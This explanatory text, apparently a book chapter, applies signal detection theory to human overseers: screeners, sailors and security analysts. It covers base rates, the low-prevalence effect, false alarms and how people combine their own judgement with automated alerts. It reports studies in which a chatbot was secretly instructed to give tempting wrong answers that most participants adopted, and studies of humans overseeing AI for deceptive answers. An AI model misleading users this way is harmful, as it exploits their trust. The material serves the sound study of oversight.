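Studies suggest that security screeners use both intuition and analysis. In *Airport Security Screeners Expertise and Implications for Interface Design*, Swann, Popovic and colleagues (2014) tracked screeners' eye movements, interviewed them and had them think aloud. In routine cases, both novices and experts relied mainly on recognition and had little difficulty. In unusual cases, the experts followed an organised sequence of steps and used the machine's controls efficiently, while the novices proceeded by trial and error.

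QUT (2024), the group's university, describes a later study of 39 screeners at work in an Australian international airport. More experienced screeners could more often decide without problem solving, such as changing how the image looked or consulting a colleague. Beginners more often passed the decision to someone else or searched slowly through the possibilities. Beginners took about six months to solve problems about as well as experienced screeners, and the researchers suggest that this skill develops more slowly than visual search.

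So experience seems to improve both ways of judging. Experts need analysis less often and are better at it. QUT does not report whether screeners were more accurate on the bags they judged without problem solving. Even if they were, those bags were probably easier, since a screener has less reason to stop and think about an obvious one.

### Is it the thinking or the extra time?

The simplest way to compare intuition with analysis is to give some people less time, but people with more time can also look at more cues, which alone can make them more accurate. In the earlier example of five equally good cues, reading all five instead of one raised accuracy from 70% to 84%. That gain comes from the extra information and would be the same if the person combined the cues intuitively.

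Extra time can help even when all the cues are visible from the start. People's impressions of the same image vary from one look to the next, so two looks give a more reliable impression than one. If the errors on the two looks were independent, averaging them would multiply d′ by the square root of two, raising a student's d′ from 1.32 to 1.87 without any change in reasoning. Real errors are partly the same on both looks, so the gain would be smaller.

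Time limits have the same problem in the experiments. Bryant's four-second limit gave people barely enough time to inspect all four cues. In one of Shaw and Nave's experiments, 485 people solved puzzles like the one about the torch. On a puzzle they had to solve without help, people with a 30-second limit were right 33% of the time, compared with 47% for people with no limit. But the researchers scored unanswered puzzles as wrong, so some of the difference may come from people who were still working when the time ran out. The puzzles also have tempting wrong answers, so people who stop to think tend to do better on them.

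Other ways of encouraging analysis can also change the information people have. When the highway engineers wrote formulas, for instance, they had measurements that they lacked when they watched the films. Such experiments can show that a whole procedure works better, which may be all an employer needs to know, but they cannot show that analysis was the reason.

A fairer test would show everyone the same image for the same time and then remove it. Some people would answer immediately, and others would have to think for 15 seconds and give reasons first. Chavaillaz and colleagues' preliminary test came close, since the image vanished after four seconds and people then had time to think, but the researchers did not vary the thinking time. The fairer test would also need familiar and unfamiliar threats. According to the recognition account, experts should gain little from the extra thinking on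 familiar threats and more on unfamiliar ones.

Researchers would also have to report d′ and c separately, because thinking about every bag for 15 seconds may simply make people more suspicious.

### How people choose between the two

Overseers usually choose for themselves when to trust their first impression. Experiments by Inbar and colleagues suggest that people base this choice partly on how a task looks. In one study, 22 students rated how much 25 choices should depend on intuition or reason, from 1 (only intuition) to 9 (only reason). Choosing a dessert scored 3, and choosing which of two cities should get a toxic waste dump scored 9.

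A separate group rated how objectively someone could judge the outcome of each choice. These ratings correlated at 0.89 with the students' preference for reason. Another group rated the extent to which people make each choice step by step, and these ratings correlated with the same preference at 0.82. Inbar and colleagues conclude that people favour analysis when a task has features they associate with analysis, such as precision or separate steps.

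These studies measured which method people thought they should use, and the choices were personal and involved no hidden threat. If overseers behave the same way, a neat list of readings may lead them to calculate and a picture may lead them to trust their impression, regardless of which they do better. This habit would be reasonable if people judged more accurately when they used the method a task encourages. The comparisons within each task in the highway-engineer study gave that idea little support, although Inbar and colleagues cite the study as evidence for it.

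### Reasoning with an AI that is sometimes wrong

Besides using intuition or analysis, an overseer can accept a machine's answer without much thought, which Shaw and Nave call *cognitive surrender*. They distinguish this from using a tool to support one's own reasoning, as people do with a calculator. They tested the idea in three experiments with 1,372 people and 9,593 trials, using a reasoning test rather than a threat detection task.

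Each participant attempted seven puzzles like the torch-and-battery one, taken from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test. Most could consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the others, each with a short explanation.

The first experiment took place in a laboratory. Of the 359 participants, 121 had no chatbot and the other 238 consulted one on just over half of the puzzles.

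| Condition | Puzzles answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they adopted its answer 80% of the time. Across all three experiments, they adopted the wrong answer in 73% of such cases, rejected it and answered correctly in 20%, and rejected it but still answered incorrectly in 7%.

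These figures overstate how often the chatbot misled people, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of for themselves. We can estimate its real effect from the first experiment. When the chatbot was wrong, accuracy fell by 14 percentage points across all puzzles, including the 47% on which people did not consult it. If it had no effect on those, it must have lowered accuracy by about 27 points on the rest. So for every 100 wrong answers people got from the chatbot, they adopted about 80, but they would otherwise have been right in only about 27 of those cases.

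On average, people did slightly better with the chatbot than without it (51% against 46%), even though about half its answers were wrong. They gained more from its right answers than they lost from its wrong ones. If they had responded the same way to a chatbot that was right about 36% of the time, they would have done as well with it as without it. That calculation would not apply to a job where a missed threat does far more harm than a false alarm.

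Shaw and Nave also inferred surrender rather than observing it directly. They counted it whenever someone consulted the chatbot and gave its wrong answer, which would include anyone who checked the answer carefully and made the same mistake.

### Who resisted wrong answers?

Among people who had consulted the chatbot and received a wrong answer, those who trusted AI more were more likely to adopt the answer rather than correct it. An increase of one standard deviation in trust multiplied the odds of adopting it by 4.4. The same increase in *need for cognition*, a measure of how much people enjoy effortful thinking, cut the odds by 54%, and the same increase in scores on a short test of fluid intelligence, or reasoning ability, cut them by 63%.

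In the first experiment, people with a higher need for cognition also consulted the chatbot less often, but once they did, they were not significantly less likely to follow its wrong answers. Part of their resistance may therefore have come from solving the puzzle before they saw the chatbot's answer.

People could not rely much on their own confidence to tell when the chatbot was wrong. In the first experiment, those with access to the chatbot were 77% confident on average, compared with 65% for those without it. In the third, people rated their confidence after every answer, and they were about as confident when the chatbot had been wrong as when it had been right.

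The third experiment also tested a way to reduce surrender. About half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a chance to win $20 for each correct answer, and found out immediately whether they were right. If we treat the decision to reject the chatbot's answer as a signal detection task, a hit is rejecting a wrong answer and a false alarm is rejecting a right one. The d′ and c in the table come from group averages and cover only the puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot.

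| Condition | Rejected a wrong answer | Rejected a right answer | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payment for accuracy or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Payment and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 1.22 | 0.81 |

People who received payment and feedback were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their threshold was only slightly lower. They rejected fewer of the chatbot's right answers, whereas general suspicion of it would have made them reject more. They still accepted most of its wrong answers.

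The time limit in the second experiment instead made people less accurate whether the chatbot was right or wrong, but there was no clear evidence that it changed how well they distinguished good advice from bad.

Resisting a wrong answer may be harder in monitoring than in these experiments, because a sailor cannot prove by reasoning alone that an aircraft is harmless, whereas a participant could check the torch puzzle with simple arithmetic. But trained overseers know their cues better than most people know these puzzles, and real monitoring systems do not give tempting wrong answers half the time. The adoption rates are therefore a poor guide to how often a screener or an analyst would accept a false "no threat".

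Shaw and Nave's third experiment also combined payment with feedback, so it cannot show which one helped. People given both did better even on a puzzle without the chatbot (64% against 42%), which suggests that they were thinking harder in general. The difference matters because an employer can pay overseers for accuracy on test cases, but often cannot tell them whether the last real contact they let pass was a threat.

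## What happens to accuracy when real threats are rare?

Half the bags in Chavaillaz and colleagues' experiment contained a weapon, but threats are much rarer at work. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers for every 1,000 women screened in North America, and weapons in hand luggage are probably rarer still. When threats are this rare, most alarms are false, even with an excellent automated monitor. Overseers also miss a larger share of the real threats. Experiments suggest this is mainly because they require more evidence before they say "threat", not because they become worse at telling threats from non-threats.

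### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one case in 1,000 is a threat, and a monitor has a hit rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. Out of 100,000 cases, 100 are threats, and the monitor flags 99 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless cases. Its *alarm precision*, the share of its alarms that are true, is therefore only 99 out of 1,098, or about 9%.

Only 9.0% of the monitor's alarms are true, but people often expect its precision to be close to 99% because they overlook how many more harmless cases there are than threats. Psychologists call this mistake the *base-rate fallacy*. Catching every threat would raise precision only to 9.1%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 50%.

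The alarms are still informative. An alarm raises the chance of a threat from 0.1% to 9%, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to about one in 99,000.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this reasoning to software that searches a computer network's logs for break-ins. He imagined a small installation that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so the base rate is 20 in a million. Even if the software flagged all 20 and raised a false alarm on just one in 100,000 harmless records, only about two-thirds of its alarms would be true. If it flagged 70% of the intrusion records, with the same false-alarm rate, that share would fall to 58%.

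Axelsson also estimated how many alarms an overseer would receive in a day. He grouped the records into 100,000 events of ten records each. A false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 events would produce about 100 false alarms and at most two true ones, so about 2% of the alarms would be true. One person might be able to investigate 102 alarms, but Axelsson doubted that anyone would still take them seriously.

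His base rate is an assumption, and it depends on what counts as a case. If the software judged each user's whole day instead of each record, a much larger share of cases would involve an intrusion. But regrouping the records would not remove any false alarms by itself, and precision would still depend on the number of false alarms per true alarm.

The overseer could also wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses policies based on waiting, and points out that acting on every alarm is costly while ignoring alarms makes the system useless. In the example with a precision of 9%, a second alarm about the same case would raise the chance of a threat to 91% if the two alarms were independent. The chance would rise much less if the same odd but harmless behaviour could trigger both alarms. Waiting also gives a real intruder more time.

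### How much evidence should an overseer require?

We can calculate the best decision threshold from the base rate and the cost of each kind of error. Suppose the sailor at the warship's console thinks there is a probability p that an aircraft is hostile. If correct decisions cost nothing, the sailor should say "threat" when

p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

To turn this into a threshold, we separate what the sailor knew beforehand from what the cues add. The cues have to favour a threat by more than a certain ratio, called β:

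β = (share of harmless cases ÷ share of threats) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

If the two bell curves of evidence are equally wide, the best threshold is

c = ln β ÷ d′

where ln is the natural logarithm. When threats and harmless cases are equally common and both errors cost the same, β is 1 and c is 0. If only one contact in 100 is a threat, β rises to 99. For a sailor with a d′ of 2, the best c is then 4.60 ÷ 2, or 2.30.

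The table shows what this sailor should do with 10,000 contacts, of which 100 are threats.

| Cost of a miss, compared with a false alarm | Best c | Threats caught | False alarms | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 2.30 | 10 of 100 | 5 | 0.05% |
| 10 times as much | 1.15 | 44 of 100 | 158 | 1.6% |
| 99 times as much | 0 | 84 of 100 | 1,571 | 16% |

If misses and false alarms are equally bad, an ideal sailor misses 90% of the threats. A sailor who caught 84 of them would also raise 1,571 false alarms and make about 17 times as many errors in total. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, this offsets the rarity of threats, and the best threshold returns to 0.

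All three rows of the table describe the same person, with the same d′, so the threshold alone can produce even a very high miss rate for rare threats. An overseer who tries only to be right as often as possible will miss most of these threats, so an employer who wants more of them caught has to decide how many false alarms to accept for each extra threat caught.

A monitor that filters the cases also changes the overseer's best threshold. If the overseer sees only flagged cases and 9% of them are threats, the base rate rises from one in 1,000 to about one in 11. If misses and false alarms are equally bad and d′ is 2, the best c falls from 3.45 to 1.16, provided that the overseer's evidence is independent of the monitor's.

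### What people do when targets are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) demonstrated it with an artificial baggage-screening task. The miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025).

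Even so, a 30% miss rate is lower than the formula gives when misses and false alarms are equally bad. Suppose someone misses 7% of targets and raises false alarms on 7% of harmless bags when half the bags contain a target, which gives a d′ of about 2.95. With targets in 1% of bags, the best threshold would be about 1.56, and the person would miss 53% of the targets.

*Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) reports that in a later experiment, where people looked for guns and knives in simulated X-ray images, misses increased considerably when the base rate fell from 50% to 2%, mainly because people set a stricter threshold for reporting a target. *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (Schneier, 2010) quotes a study by Wolfe and Van Wert that tested the opposite case, with a target in 98% of the bags. People became too ready to report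 a target and raised more false alarms. They did not answer "target" unusually fast, so the errors did not come simply from rushing the common answer.

The most thorough review, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared search at a low base rate, usually 2 to 5%, with search at a base rate of about 50%.

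| Measure | Average difference between low and medium base rates, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Decision threshold (c) | 1.80 higher when targets were rare | 1.46 to 2.14 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.13 lower when targets were rare | 0.37 lower to 0.11 higher |

The difference in threshold (c) is very large, and the difference in sensitivity (d′) could easily be due to chance. Some individual studies do find a loss of sensitivity. In *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, d′ was lower when targets were rarer, but it changed far less than c.

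Caruso and colleagues probably overestimate the shift. Small studies tended to report larger shifts than big ones, which often happens when researchers publish striking results and leave weak ones unpublished. The reviewers also lacked usable data for more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria. Few of the studies had a base rate below 1%, so we have to extrapolate their results to most real monitoring jobs.

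Some evidence about much rarer targets comes from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players screen simulated bags. In *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches and found that detection depended on the logarithm of an item's frequency. Medical Xpress (2013) reports that the game had 78 illegal items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found those 30 only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time.

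Some of these misses may come from a loss of sensitivity rather than a strict threshold, because someone who has hardly ever seen an item may fail to recognise it. The game also measured how often each kind of item appeared, rather than how often threats appeared overall. Airport screeners who often find knives could therefore still have trouble recognising a weapon that almost never appears.

Rarity also affects trained screeners. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013), new officers looked for weapons in five sets of X-ray images. Weapons were rare in every set except the fourth, according to *Scientific American's Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. The officers found a larger share of the weapons in that set, and some of the improvement carried over to the fifth. Caruso and colleagues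 found no reliable difference between professionals and novices in how much rarity shifted the threshold.

The effect appears in email as well as in images of bags. Sawyer and Hancock (2018) had people do simulated office work that involved 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were more likely to succeed when they were 1% of the messages. But each person in that group received only three attacks, so the result is weak evidence of how any one person would perform.

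### Why do people sometimes see more threats instead?

Other experiments have found the opposite. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from purple to blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue dots rarer for some students, until only 6% of dots came from the blue half of the range. These students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple.

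The same thing happened when another group judged whether 800 computer-generated faces were threatening. As threatening faces became rarer, people started to see neutral ones as threats. In a third task, people who reviewed research proposals rejected more of the ethically doubtful ones when clearly unethical proposals became rare. In the dot task, the effect persisted when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become rarer and when they paid people to keep their judgements consistent.

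Levari and colleagues call this *prevalence-induced concept change*. As real threats became rarer, an overseer affected by it would flag more and more harmless cases, and might never notice that the number of threats had fallen.

Feedback explains much of the conflict. Lyu and colleagues repeated the dot experiment online and analysed 51 people. Everyone did the task twice, once with feedback after each dot and once without, and the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10% each time. People became stricter about what counted as blue when they had feedback and looser when they did not. Their ability to tell the colours apart (d′) stayed much the same. A second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, gave similar results, except that people who did the feedback version first did not become looser in the version without feedback.

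Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice how rarely they say "blue" and compensate by saying it more often. People with feedback learn that most of their mistakes are false alarms, so they say it less often.

In searches for a hidden target, a lack of feedback usually weakens the shift towards a strict threshold without reversing it. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was about one standard deviation larger in studies with feedback after every trial than in studies with none. They also describe recent experiments on road hazards and cancerous blood cells in which the shift disappeared without feedback, but people did not become reliably looser than when targets were common. One reason may be that these targets are more firmly defined than "blue" or "threatening". If so, concept change is the greater risk for an overseer who judges vague categories, such as suspicious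 behaviour.

Caruso and colleagues suggest that laboratory studies may exaggerate the low-prevalence effect, because overseers at work seldom learn immediately whether they were right. But they compared only full feedback, no feedback, and summaries after each block of trials, not the one-sided feedback that baggage screeners get. One-sided feedback could raise the threshold even more than full feedback does, since every error screeners learned about would be a false alarm.

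When threats are rare, bad habits can also look successful. In *Improving Performance in Detection Systems*, Martinez-Moyano (2009) built a computer model of judges who adjust their thresholds after learning how their decisions turned out. He points out that a judge who misreads a case and applies the wrong threshold can still reach the right decision by accident, and then becomes more confident in both mistakes. With one threat in 1,000 cases, someone who always said "no threat" without looking would be right 99.9% of the time.

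People's beliefs about the base rate seem to matter more than the base rate itself. In experiments that Caruso and colleagues review, researchers falsely told people that some of their correct "no target" answers had been misses. People then expected more targets and found more of the real ones. In a mammography task, exaggerated reports of misses made people too ready to report cancer. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* (2026) uses the diffusion model to describe how such expectations may work. When hazards are rare, people start closer to the "harmless" boundary, so they need more evidence to reach the "hazard" boundary.

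### Three ways to miss a rare threat

A strict threshold is one of several reasons why an overseer may miss a threat, and the others call for different remedies.

| Cause | What the overseer does | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict threshold | Looks at the suspicious object and decides it is harmless | c is higher, and d′ is unchanged |
| Stopping early | Ends the search before looking at the object | "No threat" answers are faster, and the eyes land on fewer objects |
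| Falling vigilance | Responds to fewer threats as the shift goes on | Misses increase over time while the base rate stays the same |

People stop searching sooner when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews studies in which people looked at fewer objects per image and answered "no target" more quickly as targets became rarer.

Ending a search early can look like a strict threshold, because both reduce hits and false alarms. Suppose a screener examines all 12 objects in each bag, recognises a weapon 90% of the time and mistakes each harmless object for a weapon 1% of the time. The screener catches about 91% of the weapons and flags 11% of the harmless bags. If the same screener examined only six objects, chosen at random, these figures would fall to 48% and 6%. The calculated threshold, c, would rise from −0.07 to 0.81, even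 though the screener was judging each object as before.

But stopping early would also lower d′, from 2.6 to 1.5. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable fall in d′, so stopping early cannot easily explain the whole low-prevalence effect. It could still explain part of the effect, since real screeners probably look at the most suspicious objects first and would lose less sensitivity than this hypothetical screener.

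Some misses are slips. Kunar, Rich and Wolfe (2010), in *Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence*, list pressing the wrong key among the causes, along with stopping the search early and a shifted threshold. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that people who missed a rare target had often seen it but answered too quickly, and that they caught many of these mistakes when they could correct their last answer. Slips do not seem to be the main problem in harder searches. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce the low prevalence effect, including one that forced people to answer more slowly. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people detect more rare targets, but these bursts also raised false alarms.

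The *vigilance decrement* is the fall in detection during a long watch. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth demonstrated it in the 1940s by having people watch a moving clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half-hour. Overseers waiting for a brief signal, such as a blip on a radar screen, have the same kind of task. Baggage screeners have a different kind, because each image stays on the screen until they move on.

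The effects of rare threats are easy to confuse with those of falling vigilance. An experimenter who wants each person to see 20 weapons needs 40 bags at a base rate of 50%, but 1,000 bags at 2%. People who search 1,000 bags will be more tired and bored, as well as less used to seeing weapons. The new airport officers did better in the fourth set of images than in the first three, which is some evidence that tiredness is not the whole explanation.

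The two problems may also share a mechanism. Stanislaw and Todorov attribute much of the decline in factory inspectors' performance over a work shift to a change in threshold, and Caruso and colleagues cite early vigilance experiments in which the frequency of signals affected only the threshold. When a changed threshold is the cause, a rest break might help less than a reminder that threats occur, such as an inserted test threat.

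### The defender's experience and the timing of an attack

Network attacks are harder still for security analysts to judge, because each is a series of events and the attacker chooses the timing. Dutt, Ahn and Gonzalez (2013), in *Cyber Situation Awareness*, studied this with a computer simulation of a defender. The simulation was based on the theory that people judge a new event by recalling similar past events, and that they most easily recall recent and frequent ones.

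The simulated defender saw up to 25 network events, one at a time, and eight of them were threats. An impatient attacker launched all eight at the start, and a patient one saved them for the end. In one version of the defender, 90% of the events it remembered were threats, and in the other, 10% were. Some defenders declared an attack after one suspicious event, while others waited for seven. Dutt and colleagues ran each combination 500 times.

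| Defender's memory | d′ against early threats | d′ against late threats |
|---|---|---|
| 90% threats | 2.26 to 2.71 | −2.63 |
| 10% threats | −0.06 to 0.33 | −0.35 to −0.29 |

Dutt and colleagues found that a simulated defender who remembered few threats was nearly helpless, whether or not the attacker was patient. They conclude that analysts should train on many examples of threats, although this would not prepare them for a patient attacker. The finding fits the general worry about rare threats, but in experiments, people with little exposure to targets mostly keep their d′ and become stricter about reporting one.

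The high values of d′ are also misleading. A defender whose memory is full of threats will judge almost any event to be a threat. Against an impatient attacker, this bias produces correct judgments because the first eight events are threats, and the defender usually declares an attack and stops before seeing many harmless ones. Against a patient attacker, it causes repeated false alarms, and the defender often stops before the attack has begun. The difference between d′ values of 2.71 and −2.63 therefore reflects the order of events more than the defender's ability to tell threats from harmless events.

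Every simulated sequence contained an attack, so the simulation cannot show how often the jumpy defender would shut down a network on a day without one. That would be the more important question on most real days. Dutt and colleagues acknowledge that they still needed to check their predictions against human behaviour.

### When overseers stop believing the alarms

People who receive many false alarms may start to ignore true ones, or respond to them more slowly. Researchers call this the *cry-wolf effect*. Axelsson had no experiments on computer security to draw on, but he expected the effect there too, citing research from power stations and other industrial plants. That research suggested to him that most operators would lose faith in a device if half its alarms were false. He also mentioned burglars' advice, recorded in 1948, that it is better to attack a building during working hours,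 when the guards are used to false alarms.

An overseer could lose faith in a monitor because it flags too many harmless cases or because too few of its alarms are true. The share of alarms that are true, called precision, also depends on how common threats are. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of threats and raises false alarms on 1% of harmless cases. If one case in ten is a threat, 92% of its alarms will be true, but if one in 1,000 is a threat, only 9% will be, even though the monitor's accuracy is the same. The overseer sees the alarms but usually not the harmless cases that passed, so precision is easier to learn from experience than the false-alarm rate.

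Adding false alarms to an experiment without adding threats changes both the number of false alarms and the precision, so the experiment cannot show which one matters. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) tested the effect of precision more directly by varying the share of alarms that were true. About 90% of participants responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true. This suggests that people are sensitive to precision, although it does not rule out an additional effect from the number of alarms.

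Matching the response rate to the alarms' precision, the share that are true, is a poor strategy if the overseer picks alarms at random. If 9% of alarms are true, the overseer should respond to all of them when a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and to none when the two errors are equally bad. Responding to a random 9% is never the best choice. The overseer should ignore only some of the alarms only if there is other evidence about which ones are false.

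Air traffic controllers can check an alert against the aircraft on their own screens. Wickens and colleagues (2009) examined 495 alerts that warned working controllers of possible collisions, 45% of which were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but showed no sign of ignoring true ones or responding more slowly. They had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. A security officer who has to read logs for an hour to check one alarm cannot dismiss false alarms as safely, and has a stronger reason to stop checking.

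## How does an automated alert change the overseer's own judgement?

An overseer who can see the aircraft that triggered an alert can combine the alert with their own reading of the cues, and if they do this well, they can be more accurate than either source alone. In experiments, alerts usually make people more accurate, but people gain much less than they could and often do worse than the monitor alone. They tend to rely too little on a good monitor and too much on a useless one.

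### How much could an alert add?

An alert is one more uncertain cue. Suppose the sailor has a d′ of 1.5, the monitoring software has a d′ of 2.0, and their errors are independent. If the software reports how strong its evidence is, the best possible combined sensitivity is

d′ = √(1.5² + 2.0²) = 2.5

To achieve this, the sailor has to multiply the evidence from each source by that source's d′ and add the results. The two bell curves for the total then have peaks 1.5² + 2.0² = 6.25 apart, and each has a standard deviation of √6.25 = 2.5, so the combined d′ is 6.25 ÷ 2.5 = 2.5. If half of all contacts are threats and the threshold is neutral, the sailor alone is right 77% of the time, the software alone 84%, and the two together 89%. Equal weights would work almost as well here, giving a d′ of 2.47.

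Most alerts only say yes or no, so an aircraft that barely triggers the alarm looks the same to the sailor as an obvious attacker. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated how much this loss of detail costs. They found that the best possible result is close to

d′ = √(d′₁² + d′₂² − 0.3 × d′₁ × d′₂)

For the sailor and the software, this gives about 2.3 instead of 2.5.

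Even this smaller gain requires the sailor to use a different threshold after an alert than after silence. If half the aircraft are threats and the software's threshold is neutral, an alert raises the chance of a threat to 84%, and silence lowers it to 16%. When misses and false alarms are equally bad, the sailor's best threshold is about −1.1 after an alert and +1.1 after silence. With these thresholds, the sailor would report 97% of the threats and 64% of the harmless aircraft after an alert, compared with 36% and 3% after silence.

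Combining a person's judgement with an automated alert improves most on the better of the two alone when they are about equally good. Meyer and Kuchar calculate that a person with a sensitivity (d′) of 1 can reach about 1.3 with an equally sensitive monitor, but only 1.08 with a monitor whose d′ is 0.5. With a monitor whose d′ is 2, the pair can reach 2.06, so the person adds almost nothing to the monitor.

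### When the overseer and the monitor make the same mistakes

These calculations assume independent errors, but the sailor and the software may rely on the same cues. A broken transponder, for example, makes both more likely to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best combined d′ falls from 2.5 to 2.1, even with graded evidence. At a correlation of 0.75, it falls to 2.0, the same as the software's alone.

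An alert can also mislead an overseer who doesn't realise that it relies on evidence they have already used. The sailor's four cues gave a 61% chance that the aircraft was a foe. Suppose the software then raises an alert only because the aircraft is flying low, which the sailor has already taken into account. If the sailor treats the alert as a new cue, as strong as the altitude, the estimate rises to 78% even though the sailor has learned nothing more about the aircraft.

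Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, built a mathematical model of people who ignore the overlap between an aid's information and their own. In the model, an aid's benefit is the value of its new information minus the harm people do by combining it badly with what they already know. With little overlap, even a weak aid helps. With moderate overlap, a weak aid makes people less accurate and only a stronger one helps. With high overlap, giving people the aid's advice is never the best arrangement, and they should work alone until the aid is good enough to replace them. The model assumes that people ignore the overlap completely, so it cannot show how often they do.

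In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured how often people and an AI model were wrong on the same questions, using tasks similar to AI oversight, such as recognising deceptive answers and unsafe plans. They collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions and used the most common answer among three people for each question. These majority answers were right 62.5% of the time, and the AI model was right 65.3% of the time. Both were wrong on 22% of the questions, compared with the 13% expected if their errors were independent. Part of this overlap probably occurs because some questions are hard for everyone.

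Combining people's judgements with a model's could still have improved accuracy a lot. Someone who always knew whether to believe the people or the model would have been right 78% of the time. Errors were also less correlated between people and a model (0.41) than between two different models (0.60).

Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of help from a model and found that people corrected fewer of the model's errors when they had either kind. In one, people saw up to three possible answers with short reasons. In the other, the model divided the question into smaller ones and suggested answers to those it was confident about. On questions the model got wrong when working alone, people's accuracy fell from about 37% without help to 21% with the list of answers, and from 36% to 22% with the smaller questions. On questions the model got right, their accuracy rose by 7 and 12 percentage points.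 The researchers caution that these comparisons do not establish that the help caused the changes.

Making a model err differently from people is not easy either. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that people and language models tended to make similar errors in forecasting. The researchers instructed the models to correct for human errors, to disagree or to use different information. The correlation between human and model errors became negative in only one of 12 combinations of instruction and task.

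### How well do people combine the two?

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, compared people's performance with an aid against seven ways of combining their judgement with the aid's. In three experiments with about 40 people each, participants decided whether blue or orange dots were more common in an image. The more common colour made up about 52% of the dots. After practising both ways, each person judged 100 images alone and 100 with the aid. The researchers told participants that the aid was right 93% of the time, and participants learned after every image whether they had been right.

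People were correct about 84% of the time alone and 90% with the aid. They would have done better by always accepting its answer, and using its graded evidence perfectly would have made them correct about 96% of the time. The table shows how much each strategy would have changed their d′, averaged over the three experiments.

| Strategy | What the person does | Strategy's d′ minus people's actual d′ |
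|---|---|---|
| Best weighting | Gives more weight to the more sensitive source's graded evidence | 1.00 |
| Equal weighting | Gives both sources' graded evidence the same weight | 0.92 |
| Best two thresholds | Uses the ideal threshold for each answer from the aid | 0.69 |
| Either one | Says "orange" if either the person or the aid thinks so | 0.46 |
| Better one decides | Always follows whichever source is more sensitive | 0.29 |
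| Probability matching | Accepts the aid's answer in 93% of disagreements | 0.11 |
| Coin flip | Accepts the aid's answer in half of disagreements | −0.27 |

Probability matching, which means accepting the aid's answer as often as the aid is correct, came closest to people's actual d′. But people were probably not using it, because it would have shifted their threshold much further after each answer than it actually moved.

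Two other explanations fitted the data about equally well. In the first, people move their threshold in the right direction but not far enough. Their estimated thresholds were −0.54 when the aid's answer was "orange" and 0.60 when it was "blue", about half the ideal shift of 1.19 in each direction. In the second, each person accepts the aid's answer in a fixed share of disagreements, anywhere from none to all. Bartlett and McCarley prefer the first explanation because the second implies that people have no common tendency.

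People who use thresholds will mostly overrule a monitor when their own evidence is strong, which is when they are most likely to be right. But those who accept the monitor's answer at random will overrule it just as often when they can barely see the target.

In two of the experiments, the aid also showed how strong its evidence was as a number. This did not make people noticeably more accurate, although they could have used a simple rule, such as accepting the aid's answer whenever the number was high. A scoring system that rewarded correct answers and penalised mistakes did not clearly help either.

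People use aids inefficiently in more realistic tasks too. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021) repeated the comparison with people looking for knives in X-ray images, again with an aid that was right 93% of the time. Their performance was closest to the coin-flip strategy, the worst the researchers considered. Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, reanalysed five experiments in which people used facial recognition software to judge whether two images showed the same person. People using the software consistently did worse than the software alone.

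Underusing an automated aid hurts performance most when the aid is good. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), 127 people did a detection task with aids of different reliability. Their performance fell furthest below the best possible level when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. We would expect this if people adjust their threshold too little. An aid that is barely better than guessing should hardly move the threshold, so a small shift barely hurts performance, but an excellent aid should move it much further.

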